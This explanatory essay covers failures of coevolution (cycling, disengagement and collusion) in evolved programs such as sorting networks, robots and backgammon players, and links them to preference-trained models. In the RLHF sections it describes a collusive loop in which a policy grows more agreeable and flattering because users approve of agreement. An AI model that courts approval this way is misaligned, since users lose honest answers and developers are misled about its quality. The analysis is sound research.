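# Pathologies of coevolution when models and human preferences adapt to each other

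## What coevolution is, and how it applies to models trained on human preferences

Coevolution is a process in which two populations, or two learners, adapt to each other at the same time. The term comes from biology. For example, when foxes catch the slower rabbits, the surviving rabbits are faster, and slower foxes then go hungry. Since about 1990, computer scientists have also used coevolution to breed programs, with one population supplying the tests for another. Something similar may happen with chatbots and recommender systems. Companies train them on people's preferences, and what people see during hours of use may change those preferences. If it does, models and users are adapting to each other, and the failures that researchers know from coevolving programs could also occur between them.

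*Rules of Engagement* (Cartlidge, 2004), a thesis on coevolving programs, calls a system coevolutionary only if each individual's fitness, meaning its propensity to survive and reproduce, varies with other individuals that are themselves evolving in response. A tennis player who practises against a ball machine is not coevolving with it, nor is a player who draws opponents at random from a pool of people who never learn. Cartlidge also excludes periods too short for the other side to respond. Over such a period, one side can adapt to the other as it would to altitude or temperature, without the other adapting in return.

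### Relative fitness and the external standard

Ordinary optimisation has a fixed goal. An engineer looking for the lightest bridge that carries forty tonnes would give a design the same score today and in ten years, so the ranking of any two designs stays the same.

In coevolution, a candidate's score is its relative fitness (sometimes called "subjective fitness"), which means how well it does against its current partners or judges. One candidate can outscore another this month and trail it next month even though neither has changed. This way of scoring is attractive because nobody has to define good tennis, for example, when counting wins is enough. The drawback is what the handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* calls the "lack of an explicit yardstick", which makes it hard to judge whether a coevolving system is making progress.

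An external standard is a measure of quality that stays fixed as the two sides change. Coevolution researchers call it objective fitness. Without one, a rising score is almost no evidence of improvement. Suppose population A used to win half its games against population B and now wins 60 per cent. A may have improved, B may have got worse while A stayed the same, or both may have got worse, with B declining faster. A flat score is no more informative, since two sides that improve at the same rate keep splitting their games evenly. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) quotes the biologists Dawkins and Krebs as saying that modern predators may be no better at catching modern prey than their ancestors were at catching ancestral prey, and yet might massacre the ancestral prey.

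Cartlidge gives the everyday example of A-levels, the school-leaving exams in England and Wales. By 2003, the pass rate had risen for 21 years running. Students might have been getting better or the exams easier, and because exams and teaching adapt to each other, the pass rate alone could not show which. Cartlidge proposed giving a small sample of students the same secret exam every year. This would provide an external standard, but only as long as the exam stayed secret.

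Miconi distinguishes three kinds of improvement. A newcomer can be better than its ancestors against today's opponents, against every opponent met so far, or against every possible opponent. Selection directly produces only improvement against today's opponents. People who set up coevolving systems usually hope for improvement against all possible opponents, which selection does not guarantee.

### Cycling, disengagement and collusion

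A population cycles when it keeps returning to earlier behaviour even though each step looks like an improvement. If nearly everyone plays rock, paper does well and spreads, then scissors does well against paper, and then rock comes back. Each switch is a real gain against current opponents, but the population ends up where it started because the relation is intransitive: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, describe such a population as one that "chases its own tail". Cartlidge points out another cause, which is that selection on relative fitness rewards only what works against current opponents. A population can therefore lose a skill that those opponents no longer test, and then have to acquire it again.

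Disengagement is a loss of gradient that occurs when one side is so far ahead that all of the other side's candidates score alike, so selection cannot favor the better ones. If a grandmaster tests a room of beginners by playing them, every beginner loses, and the results don't show who is most promising. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2022), in *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest for health and well-being*, measure disengagement as the gap between the two sides' average share of victories. At a gap of 1, every member of one side beats every member of the other, selection becomes random, and both populations drift through random mutation. A built-in advantage for one side makes disengagement more likely. Graded scores can prevent it. For example, the grandmaster could rank the beginners by how many moves each survived. Miconi, whose simulated creatures received graded scores,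 never saw a loss of gradient on his tasks.

In a collusive equilibrium, also called a mediocre stable state, both sides score acceptably while quality by an external standard stays low. Cartlidge gives the example of two chess players who each deliberately lose when playing Black. Both win half their games, as they would in an honest contest between equals, but neither learns any chess. A player who started trying to win as Black would score above half, so the arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Something else, such as the threat of retaliation, must sustain it.

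### How a model learns from preferences

Most people find it hard to say what makes an answer good, but fairly easy to say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on such comparisons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls RLHF arguably the most common approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

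1. People read two answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers collect many such comparisons.
2. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model. It takes a question and an answer as input and returns one number, a prediction of how much people will like the answer.
3. The model that users will eventually meet writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because it amounts to a rule for producing outputs. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the policy's starting point.

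The usual link between people's choices and the reward model's numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer one score, $r$, and derives the chance that people prefer A to B from the difference in scores:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the formula gives about 0.82, so A should win about 82 of 100 comparisons. Equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

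This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction the same. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. If a policy averaged 2 under last year's reward model and its successor averages 3 under a new one, those figures don't show that the answers got better, which is the same problem as with A-levels.

The formula also scores all answers on a single scale. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by a larger majority than in either of those comparisons. No set of reward scores can fit a group that mostly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

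### Which part is which

In RLHF, the candidates are the model's outputs, and the evaluators are people or the reward model that stands in for them. An output's relative fitness is the share of comparisons it wins, or its reward score. In a recommender system, the candidates are posts or videos, and a click often counts as a vote.

The external standard is harder to identify. For arithmetic, it can be correctness. For advice about a divorce, it might be what the user would think after reflection and with the facts in hand, or it might be the user's well-being a year later. These can disagree, and both are hard to measure. Still, anyone who calls a flattering assistant a failure is already using some standard other than the user's approval, and should say which. A sceptic could reply that there is no standard beyond what people happen to prefer. Cartlidge takes that view of nature, where an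 extinction is objectively neither good nor bad, but he concludes that someone with no concept of objective fitness has no grounds for being disappointed by a result. The sceptic would likewise have no grounds for being disappointed by a chatbot that flatters its users.

These failures have rough counterparts in models trained on human preferences. In cycling, a policy would move from terse answers to chatty ones and back as raters tire of each. Disengagement would occur when raters cannot tell a sound proof from a subtly broken one, so their choices are split nearly evenly and give training little signal. Collusion is the easiest to imagine: users approve of answers that agree with them, and the policy becomes more agreeable. Tomašev and colleagues include a version of this in their mathematical model of users and personal assistants. Their simulated users rely on an assistant as long as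 its picture of their values matches those values, so heavy use can continue while both the values and the picture drift away from the conditions the users live in. The researchers call this a trust trap.

### Three loops that are easy to confuse

Suppose a company finds that its raters favour long answers more than they did a year ago. At least three different processes could explain this.

The reward model may change during training. As training proceeds, the policy writes answers unlike any in the original comparisons, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. Developers then collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. This changes the estimate of human preferences, even if the preferences themselves stay the same. By Cartlidge's definition, the policy and the reward model are coevolving, since each adapts to changes in the other. If developers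 train the reward model once and freeze it, there is no coevolution, because the policy is optimising against a fixed goal. If the policy exploits errors in that goal, the fault is serious, but the remedy is a better goal.

A system's outputs may also change what people want, which is called an induced preference shift. Someone who reads long answers every day, for example, may come to expect them and find short ones curt. This becomes a loop when developers train the next model on the shifted preferences. If the loop converges on one output, taste or belief and keeps it in place, the result is called lock-in.

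A third possibility is that different people are answering. Suppose 60 of 100 users prefer short answers and 40 prefer long ones, and half of those who prefer short answers leave because the model is long-winded. Of the 70 who remain, 57 per cent prefer long answers, up from 40 per cent. In Bradley–Terry terms, the score of a long answer minus that of a short one has risen from about −0.4 to about +0.3, although nobody has changed their mind. Biological populations evolve in much the same way. Rabbits become faster over generations because the slow ones leave fewer young, not because any single rabbit speeds up. A change in who answers is part of coevolution only if the model's outputs drove people away. It isn't if the company merely switched to a cheaper supplier of raters.

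A remedy for one loop may do nothing for another. Collecting new comparisons fixes an outdated reward model, but it does not undo a shift in preferences that the model caused, and may train that shift into the next model. Aggregate approval figures cannot distinguish the loops, so a company would have to show the same people the same pair of answers before and after they use the system, and compare any change in their choices with the change among similar people who did not use it.

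### Where the comparison may fail

Most of what researchers know about these failures comes from competitive coevolution, in which one side gains when the other loses. Users and raters differ from an opposing population of programs in ways that could undermine the comparison, and how much each difference matters probably varies by system.

In a competitive system, a test survives because candidates fail it. Nobody selects raters for rejecting answers, apart from the specialists whom companies pay to break their models, so an arms race between users and chatbots is unlikely. The lack of a contest is less reassuring about collusion, because coevolution can also run away when neither side is trying to beat the other. Miconi describes the biologist Ronald Fisher's account of sexual selection, in which females start with a mild preference for some ornament. A female who shares the preference then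 has more attractive sons, so preference and ornament strengthen each other until the ornament becomes too much of a burden to grow further.

A company can update a model within weeks, while a person's values may take years to change. If people barely respond between updates, they are close to a fixed target, and the case falls outside Cartlidge's definition of coevolution. But tastes and particular beliefs can change faster than values. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues (2024) in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. This shows that people can change in response to a model, but not that there is a loop, which would also require the model to adapt to the people it had changed.

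Unlike coevolving programs, which are shaped only by their contests, people are also influenced from outside the loop by friends, jobs and newspapers, and they find out for themselves when advice was bad. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, three of the four forces on a user's values come from somewhere other than the user's own assistant: random exploration, the influence of neighbours, and learning from the surrounding conditions. This is an assumption of the model, and the neighbours have assistants too, so their influence is only partly independent. Developers can also anchor the loop by mixing in reference data, which is training data from outside it. Whether these outside influences are enough to anchor the loop depends on their strength relative to the loop's own influence, which has to be measured in each system.

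## Number games and sorting networks: cycling and lost selection pressure

Much of the early enthusiasm for coevolving programs came from *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990), which used coevolution to design sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that puts numbers in order. Each comparison checks two positions and swaps their contents if the larger number comes first. Three numbers can be sorted by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. For sixteen numbers, nobody knew the shortest list. In 1962, Bose and Nelson needed 65 comparisons and conjectured that this was the minimum. Others got down to 63 and 62, and in 1969 Green found a network of 60, which was still the record when Hillis began.

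A sorting network that correctly sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers, so $2^{16}$, or 65,536, test lists are enough to verify a 16-input network. Hillis therefore had an external standard, which most people who use coevolution lack.

Hillis first tried ordinary evolution, with a population of 65,536 networks and up to 5,000 generations. Each network's score was the share of randomly sampled lists it sorted, and the better half of the population reproduced. The best network had 65 comparisons, no better than the result from 1962. Populations got stuck on designs that small changes could only make worse. The tests were also too easy. After a few generations, nearly every network passed nearly all of them, so the scores did little to distinguish better networks from worse ones.

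Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each member of a second population, the "parasites", was a set of 10 to 20 lists and scored a point for every list that its opposing network failed to sort. Runs with parasites consistently produced better networks, and did so faster. The best network had 61 comparisons, one more than Green's. If many networks shared a flaw, lists that exposed it spread, so no flawed design could dominate for long. A few lists per generation were enough, because the lists that survived were the ones that networks still failed to sort.

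### Breeding large numbers

Later attempts to repeat this success on other problems often failed, and the reasons are hard to see in a complicated problem. Watson and Pollack's number games are simple enough to show them. In the first game, each individual is a string of 100 bits, its value is the number of 1s, and the individual with the higher value wins when two meet. A programmer could select for high values directly, but the game selects only on wins and losses, which leaves the value as an external standard that researchers can plot. Mutation is as likely to write a 0 as a 1, so a population without selection drifts towards a value of 50. A population above 50 therefore declines when it loses selection pressure.

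In *Co-evolutionary Design II*, Noble describes two populations of 25 that supplied each other's opponents. Both populations reached the maximum when each individual played 15 opponents, but they periodically disengaged when each played only one.

The number of opponents matters because only some of them reveal differences between candidates. Suppose population A has values from 60 to 70, while 24 members of B are above 75 and one is at 65. Only the one at 65 separates the better half of A from the worse half. An individual in A has a 4 per cent chance of meeting that opponent if it plays one random member of B, and a 60 per cent chance if it plays 15 different random members. Cartlidge found that larger samples and larger populations make disengagement rarer but do not eliminate it.

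Selection also makes the problem worse. The member of B at 65 is the most useful test in its population, but it loses more games than its neighbours and so leaves fewer offspring. As one side approaches total victory, selection removes those of its members that could still have distinguished between the other side's candidates.

Cartlidge distinguishes several kinds of disengagement:

- In full disengagement, no sample of the current opponents would separate the candidates. Both populations drift until mutation happens to bring them back within reach of each other.
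- In contingent disengagement, the candidates score alike only because of the opponents they happened to draw. A different draw could restore the gradient in the next generation.
- In asymmetrical disengagement, one side has reached the optimum. When every network sorts every list, all lists are equally useless and drift, but a network that gets worse may still lose to some of them. Here disengagement is a sign of success.
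- In collusive disengagement, a population splits into specialists who all score about the same. Pure guessers of heads and pure guessers of tails, for example, are each right half the time against a fair coin. Neither population drifts, because selection still removes anyone who departs from the arrangement.

Coevolving populations that fully disengage can do worse than a population evolved against random opponents. Cartlidge evolved one population against random strings drawn anew each generation, and it hovered around 60 ones. Most of the random opponents were too strong or too weak to be informative, but a few always fell in the useful range. Coevolving populations that stayed engaged did about 30 points better, while those that disengaged fell back to about 50.

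### Going round in circles

In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each individual has several numbers instead of one, and the dimension on which two individuals differ least decides the contest. For example, three individuals might be A = (1, 6), B = (4, 5) and C = (2, 4).

- A against B: the differences are 3 and 1, so the second number decides. Since 6 is more than 5, A wins.
- B against C: the differences are 2 and 1, so the second number decides again. Since 5 is more than 4, B wins.
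- C against A: the differences are 1 and 2, so the first number decides. Since 2 is more than 1, C wins.

A population at B can therefore move to A, then to C, and then back to B, with each newcomer beating the individual it replaces. If the aim is high numbers, the total is a reasonable external standard. It goes from 9 to 7 to 6 and back to 9, so two of the three apparent improvements lower it. In the ten-dimensional version that Noble describes, objective fitness fell under this rule because of selection, not drift.

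An intransitive game does not always have this effect. In *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, Funes and Pujals analysed a single individual that is replaced by a random mutant whenever the mutant beats it. They proved that the individual moves steadily in the direction of the average winning step, or wanders at random if that average is zero. In the two-number version of Watson and Pollack's game, half of the winning mutants are better on both numbers. The other half gain a little on one number and lose more on the other, but their net losses are too small to cancel the first half's gains, so the individual makes progress despite the intransitivity. In some deceptive games, however, the steady movement leads to individuals that lose to their own ancestors.

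Funes and Pujals's result probably differs from Noble's because of the set-up. Funes and Pujals studied one lineage with two numbers that could grow without limit, while Noble describes populations with ten numbers, each with a maximum. When Funes and Pujals confined an intransitive game to a bounded region, their climber could approach the best point but never settled there.

More favourable proofs exist for games in which optimal play is well defined. *A General Upper Bound for the Runtime of a Coevolutionary Algorithm* (Benford and Lehre, 2025) gives an upper bound on the time a coevolutionary algorithm needs to find an optimal strategy, with high probability, in any impartial combinatorial game, such as Nim, where both players have the same moves available. For many of these games, the bound is polynomial in the number of positions or only somewhat worse.

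### Forgetting

Populations can also cycle when the candidates don't beat one another in a circle, as rock, paper and scissors do, because they can lose skills that current opponents no longer test. Suppose lists come in two kinds, X and Y, and a network may sort one kind, both or neither. A network that sorts both is at least as good as any other on every test. But once all the networks sort X, lists of kind X score nothing and disappear from the test population. A network that sorts only Y now does better than one that sorts only X, and just as well as one that sorts both. Mutation gradually removes the ability to sort X, and then lists of kind X start winning again.

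Cartlidge describes another route to cycling, which Dawkins and Krebs suggested. Predators evolve to be large enough to swallow their prey, and prey evolve to be too large to swallow. Larger bodies need more resources, and eventually one side can no longer compete. Selection then favours smaller bodies on both sides, since the other side no longer needs the extra size, and the race can start again.

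### Looking for cycles after the fact

A graph of relative fitness over time cannot show any of this, because the opponents change from one generation to the next. In 1995, Cliff and Miller, who were coevolving simulated pursuers and evaders, proposed the "current individual versus ancestral opponent" (CIAO) plot. After a run ends, the best individual of each generation in one population plays the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. Each game is a cell in a grid, and darker cells mark bigger wins.

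If a population has improved steadily, the grid's shading changes gradually, with the biggest wins against the oldest opponents. Regular cycling should produce diagonal bands, because the current champion beats recent opponents, loses to older ones, and beats even older ones.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, tested this reading on populations that played rock, paper, scissors. In the simplest version, each individual consisted of three probabilities, one per move. The populations cycled about once every 40 generations, and the plot showed bands, although the researchers had to blur and filter it to make them clear. None of the 22 published plots they found had regular bands. Of these, 8 showed progress, 4 showed no progress, and 10 had an irregular tartan pattern.

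Cartlidge and Bullock showed that random drift can produce tartan as well as irregular cycling, so tartan alone is not evidence of cycling, as some researchers had assumed. Populations drift when they disengage, so the same plot could come from a system in which selection keeps changing direction or from one in which selection has stopped, and these need different remedies. Cartlidge and Bullock recommend adding measures specific to the problem, such as a record of every generation in which the best player strongly favours paper.

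Miconi points out that even a smoothly shaded plot cannot establish progress against all possible opponents, because it only shows results against ancestors. The method also requires access to the old opponents. A company can store every version of a chatbot, but it cannot bring back users as they were before they used the chatbot. The closest substitute is a record of the choices those users made at the time.

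### Keeping old opponents

If populations cycle because they lose the ability to beat earlier opponents, one remedy is to keep testing them against those opponents. Rosin's hall of fame, from 1997, stores the best individual of every generation. New individuals play a sample of these champions as well as their current opponents, so a strategy that works only against current opponents is less likely to spread.

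In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, Nolfi and Floreano compared runs with and without such an archive. In their simulations, one small wheeled robot hunted another in a walled arena. The predator had a camera, while the prey had only short-range sensors but could move twice as fast. Without the archive, predators alternated between chasing and lying in wait, and prey between keeping still near a wall and moving fast. Chasing worked against still prey but not fast prey, while lying in wait worked against fast prey but not still prey. In the best run, fast movement appeared among the prey at generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and came back at generations 58 and 98. Each robot already had to face the champions of the previous ten generations, so testing against recent opponents was not enough to prevent the cycling.

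Nolfi and Floreano then used a "hall of fame", drawing each robot's ten opponents at random from all earlier generations. Both sides now improved steadily against the full set of champions, and sudden switches of strategy became rare. Robots evolved with the hall of fame did better when matched against robots evolved without it, though by less than expected from the improvement curves.

A growing archive requires more computation, and Nolfi and Floreano object that it also steadily weakens the pressure to respond to current opponents. By generation 100 in their set-up, only about one of a robot's ten opponents came from the last ten generations, compared with all ten in the version without an archive. Cartlidge argues that as the share of opponents that are still evolving approaches zero, the archive becomes a fixed test and coevolution turns back into ordinary optimisation. The population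 can then get stuck, as Hillis's first networks did.

Another experiment by Nolfi and Floreano supports the objection. When they gave the prey a wide-angle camera, plain coevolution produced sustained progress without an archive. Adding the hall of fame still raised the robots' scores against their own ancestors, but in three of four comparisons between the two kinds of run, the robots from plain coevolution were the harder opponents. Results varied a lot between the ten repetitions, so this is weak evidence that archives do harm, though it is better evidence that high scores against ancestors can be misleading.

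A variant by Olsson keeps the hall of fame smaller by admitting an individual only if it beats every current and stored opponent. The other population is frozen until such an individual appears. This saves computation, but in a game like rock, paper, scissors there may be no such individual. Remembering the past also does not always prevent wandering. Funes and Pujals found that in a perfectly balanced game, a climber that accepts only mutants able to beat a whole line of its predecessors still moves at random.

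A Pareto archive keeps every individual that no other individual dominates. One individual dominates another if it does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. Dominance can't form a cycle, even when wins in the game do. In the example above, A, B and C each have a win that the other two lack, so none dominates another and the archive keeps all three. The archive also helps prevent forgetting, because an individual with a rare skill survives as long as some opponent in the comparison tests that skill.

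The archive may, however, keep nearly every individual. Cartlidge notes that the non-dominated set takes a lot of computation to find, can grow very large, and may then hardly change. The method also produces a collection of individuals instead of a single answer, with no obvious rule for when to use which. It can still help where success depends heavily on who the opponents are. Noble reports that Pareto selection outperformed standard coevolution in work on Texas Hold'em poker.

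### Holding back the stronger side

Archives do little for a population that loses to everyone, because it needs opponents it can sometimes beat. Remedies for disengagement therefore change the reward of the stronger side, usually the tests. Rosin's phantom parasite removes the extra reward for total victory, so a parasite that beats all five of its opponents scores the same as one that beats four. This is easy to add, but four wins still score higher than three, so the pressure to get far ahead remains. Ficici and Pollack instead proposed adding a third population of "friendly" opponents and rewarding tests that the friendly side passes and the hostile side fails. This keeps tests solvable but makes the system more complicated.

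Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, took their remedy from biology. A parasite that spreads through contact between hosts does badly if it confines them to bed, so the common cold is mild. Cartlidge and Bullock accordingly gave parasites the highest fitness for winning most of their contests, but not all. Cartlidge later expressed this "reduced virulence" as a formula:

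$$f = \frac{2x}{\lambda} - \frac{x^2}{\lambda^2}$$

Here $x$ is a parasite's score divided by the best parasite score of that generation, and $\lambda$, between 0.5 and 1, sets the virulence. Fitness peaks at 1 when $x$ equals $\lambda$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.75, each parasite plays five contests, and the best one wins all five. The best parasite has $x = 1$ and a fitness of $2/0.75 - 1/0.5625$, or about 0.89. A parasite with four wins has $x = 0.8$ and a fitness just under 1.

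| Contests won | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

With $\lambda = 1$, more wins always give a parasite higher fitness, as in ordinary coevolution. With $\lambda = 0.75$, the undefeated parasite ranks below those with three or four wins, so the parasites that distinguish between hosts leave the most offspring.

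Cartlidge tested this in the number game by giving parasites an advantage. Their mutations wrote a 1 three times out of four, while host mutations did so half the time. In a typical run with $\lambda = 1$, the populations disengaged twice, the second time for about 250 generations, but with $\lambda = 0.75$ they stayed engaged throughout. When nine in ten parasite mutations wrote a 1, ordinary populations disengaged within 50 generations and did not recover, but those with reduced virulence from the start stayed engaged. Cartlidge and Bullock had already seen the same contrast when they gave parasites extra strings of bits, and their results with sorting networks suggested that reducing virulence could also help on practical problems.

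Cartlidge also compared reduced virulence with the phantom parasite, using 50 runs per setting. The phantom parasite led to less disengagement than ordinary coevolution. It did less well than reduced virulence with $\lambda = 0.75$ or $0.5$ when the parasites' advantage was large, and its effect depended more on the mutation rate.

Reducing virulence also weakens the pressure to improve. Cartlidge measured this by having a single population play against itself, which kept it engaged at every setting. The average individual reached 99.1 per cent of the maximum with $\lambda = 1$, 94.8 per cent with 0.75, and 75.1 per cent with 0.5. The best setting is therefore the highest one that still prevents disengagement, but this depends on how large an advantage one side has, which is hard to know in advance. Once populations had fully disengaged, lowering $\lambda$ did not re-engage them any sooner,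 because all parasites then scored the same and the formula could not distinguish between them. It helped only after the populations had re-engaged by chance, when it made them less likely to disengage again.

A remedy for one failure can also cause another. Cartlidge showed this with a game in which hosts need many "heads" genes to beat a parasite that tosses heads and many "tails" genes to beat one that tosses tails. Under ordinary coevolution, the hosts swung between heads and tails genes. Cartlidge then added resource sharing, a common way to preserve diversity, in which the hosts that beat a given parasite split one point. The swings stopped, but the hosts divided into heads specialists and tails specialists. As a group they won about half their contests, and none could beat a parasite that made the opposite toss. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and no sharing, the hosts became generalists that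 could beat some parasites of either type. With both $\lambda = 0.5$ and sharing, they first split into specialists and then became generalists.

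## Self-taught backgammon: how two learners settle into mediocrity, and why these did not

When Cartlidge's simulated hosts split into heads specialists and tails specialists, selection kept working but held both populations where they were. Such a state is hard to spot. In a bare guessing game, where one population tosses coins and another predicts the results, specialists score the same as random guessers as long as the coins are fair. Specialists are worse only by an external standard, such as each predictor's accuracy against the coin that suits it least, where a specialist would never be right and a random guesser would still be right half the time.

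Cartlidge argues that neither side can drift out of this state. If the coins began to favour heads, the heads specialists would win more often and multiply, and coins that favoured tails would then do better. In the bare game, this restores the balance between the groups but doesn't penalise a predictor for leaving its group, since any predictor scores half against fair coins whatever it guesses. In Cartlidge's simulation, hosts that leave their group do worse. Hosts and parasites have 100 genes each, and when a parasite tosses heads, a host must match at least 30 of its heads genes, and likewise for tails. Against a parasite with 50 genes of each kind, a host with 90 heads genes matches about 45 if the toss is heads and 5 if it is tails, so it wins half its contests. A host with 50 of each, in random positions, matches about 25 either way and loses nearly every time. Specialists' offspring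 that drift towards the middle therefore tend to die out before they can become good generalists.

### The meta-game of learning

Blair and Pollack (1997), in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, explain how these programs can collude without planning to. A trait can spread because it makes candidates better at the task, or because it restricts what other candidates can do. They call the first influence the performer and the second the infiltrator. They treat the interaction between the two as a "meta-game of learning", distinct from the game that the programs are learning to play. One program can fill both roles.

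In chess, X could be the games in which the players exchange queens early. The infiltrator's strategy is to exchange queens whenever possible, a habit that spreads to other candidates and brings more games into X. The performer's strategy is to specialise in X, perhaps neglecting other positions. The two strategies reinforce each other, because skill at X is more useful when more games take place there, and exchanging queens is more useful to candidates who are good at X. The population can get stuck on queenless chess even if players who were good at both kinds of position would be stronger.

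A second learner can break this loop. Suppose populations A and B now play each other, so that each also evaluates the other's candidates. If A keeps exchanging queens, selection in B favours players who are good without queens, and exchanging queens then no longer helps A.

But a second learner can also create a new loop if B's candidates exchange queens too. When A is skilled in X, it gains by exchanging queens, and these exchanges make skill in X useful to B. Once B has that skill, it also gains by exchanging queens, which makes skill in X useful to A. Each side's skill still reduces what the other gains by entering X, so whether the populations get stuck depends on which effect is stronger in that game. A similar loop could form around a chatbot. If people find it good at summarising documents, they may bring it more documents, and training on those conversations could make it better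 at summaries while its other skills go unused.

Blair and Pollack name several forms of collusion between players:

- They draw every game, so neither side has a loss to learn from.
- They keep to one style of play and never explore the rest of the game, which leaves them vulnerable to anyone who plays differently.
- They take turns giving away easy wins by opening with poor moves, much like the chess players who throw their games as Black.

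### Teachers and students

In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), Pollack and Blair also describe the meta-game as a lesson in which a teacher tries to expose a student's weaknesses and the student tries to avoid correction. The teacher may ask questions that are too easy if its rewards are too closely tied to the student's, or too hard if it gains when the student fails. Collusion and disengagement then result from opposite errors in setting the teacher's rewards.

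Pollack and Blair call the collusive outcomes "mediocre stable states" and say that they are Nash equilibria of the meta-game. They can be equilibria even though either chess player could win more games by trying to win as Black, because the meta-game rewards the student for avoiding correction rather than for winning. This explanation is an interpretation, since Pollack and Blair do not write out the payoffs.

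Their example from human education is a student who gets all the answers right and gives the teacher a good evaluation for not asking harder questions. Users who reward a chatbot for agreeing with them may have a similar arrangement with it. Cartlidge describes the pressure on teachers in England, where test results affect a school's place in the league tables and possibly its teachers' jobs. Teachers and pupils then both benefit from high marks, even if the pupils didn't earn them. In 2001, the authorities annulled the results of 11 primary schools because they could not be sure that the pupils' work was their own. In *Co-evolutionary Learning*, Sklar, Blair and Pollack (1998) proposed software tutors that learn from their human students while the students learn from them, a setting where the same problem could arise.

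### Breaking up a collusive equilibrium

Cartlidge's best-known example of collusion comes from the trenches of the First World War. Allied and German troops avoided killing each other unnecessarily, fired their artillery at the same time each day, and did not attack at mealtimes. Officers ended this by ordering small raids on enemy trenches and rotating the troops regularly, so that soldiers kept facing strangers with whom they had no understanding. The arrangement was a failure to the officers, but it kept the soldiers alive, so whether collusion counts as a failure depends on the external standard used to judge it.

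In 1998, Ficici and Pollack tried to prevent mediocre stable states by using friendly opponents as well as hostile ones. In their game, one population generates strings of 0s and 1s, and a friendly and a hostile population try to predict them. With only friendly predictors, a string of all 1s would satisfy both sides and leave them nothing to learn. With only hostile predictors, generators could produce strings too irregular for anyone to predict, leaving the predictors no gradient to learn from. Using both kinds rules out both outcomes, because a generator needs a pattern that friendly predictors can learn but hostile ones have not yet learned.

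Cartlidge objects that this assumes a test can be cooperative and competitive at once. He classifies it as a remedy for disengagement, and wrote in 2004 that he knew of no technique developed specifically against mediocre stability. The problem is still open. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) cites Ficici and Pollack on how hard it is to avoid both the collapse of one side and an equilibrium in which neither side innovates. It also cites Moran and Pollack's 2019 finding that mixing cooperation with competition can make strategies grow more complex.

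Reduced virulence turned Cartlidge's specialists into generalists because it moved the parasites away from the collusive state. In that state, parasites win about half their contests, but with $\lambda = 0.5$, the fittest parasites win half as often as the best one. Selection therefore makes the parasites easier to match, and hosts gain less from specialising.

### A hill-climber that learned backgammon

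Blair and Pollack developed the meta-game to explain the success of self-play in backgammon. In 1992, Gerald Tesauro compared two neural networks that had learned the game, one from moves chosen by a human expert and the other by playing thousands of games against itself. The self-taught network eventually became stronger, and a later version, TD-Gammon, played at world master level. This was surprising because self-play had run into serious difficulties in chess, Go and other games. Tesauro used temporal difference learning, which trains a network to predict the outcome of a game from each position. Blair and Pollack suspected that self-play and backgammon itself contributed more to the success than this training method did, so they tried a much simpler one.

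In backgammon, two players roll dice and move their pieces in opposite directions around a board of 24 points. A player who lands on a lone opposing piece sends it back to the start, and the first player to take all their pieces off the board wins. Pollack and Blair's network had 3,980 adjustable weights, all initially zero. It scored the position after each legal move and chose the move with the highest score. The first version of the algorithm had three steps:

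1. Add random noise to the champion's weights to create a challenger.
2. Have the champion and the challenger play a number of games.
3. If the challenger wins more than half of them, make it the new champion.

The networks improved rapidly and then, as Pollack and Blair put it, "sank into mediocrity". It can take hundreds of games to tell which of two similar backgammon players is better, so lucky challengers were replacing better champions. Pollack and Blair therefore had the champion and challenger play pairs of games with the same dice rolls and the order of play reversed. A challenger now had to win three games out of four, and when one did, they moved the champion's weights only 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's.

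Pollack and Blair measured progress against an external standard, PUBEVAL, a program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts and that took no part in the network's training. The network's share of wins against PUBEVAL rose from zero to about 33 per cent by generation 20,000, but then began to falter. Challengers also succeeded more often as the champion improved. Pollack and Blair explain that small changes to a good network leave most of its moves the same, so many challengers are nearly as good as the champion and can win a short match. The decline may therefore have been drift caused by noisy selection, which is a different failure from collusion.

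To remedy this, they made the champion harder to replace. From generation 10,000, a challenger had to win five games out of six, and from generation 70,000, seven out of eight. If games were independent, a challenger with a 45 per cent chance of winning each game would pass the original test 24 per cent of the time, and one with a 55 per cent chance would pass 39 per cent of the time. Under the seven-out-of-eight rule, these figures fall to about 2 and 6 per cent, so fewer challengers succeed, but a larger share of those that do are better than the champion.

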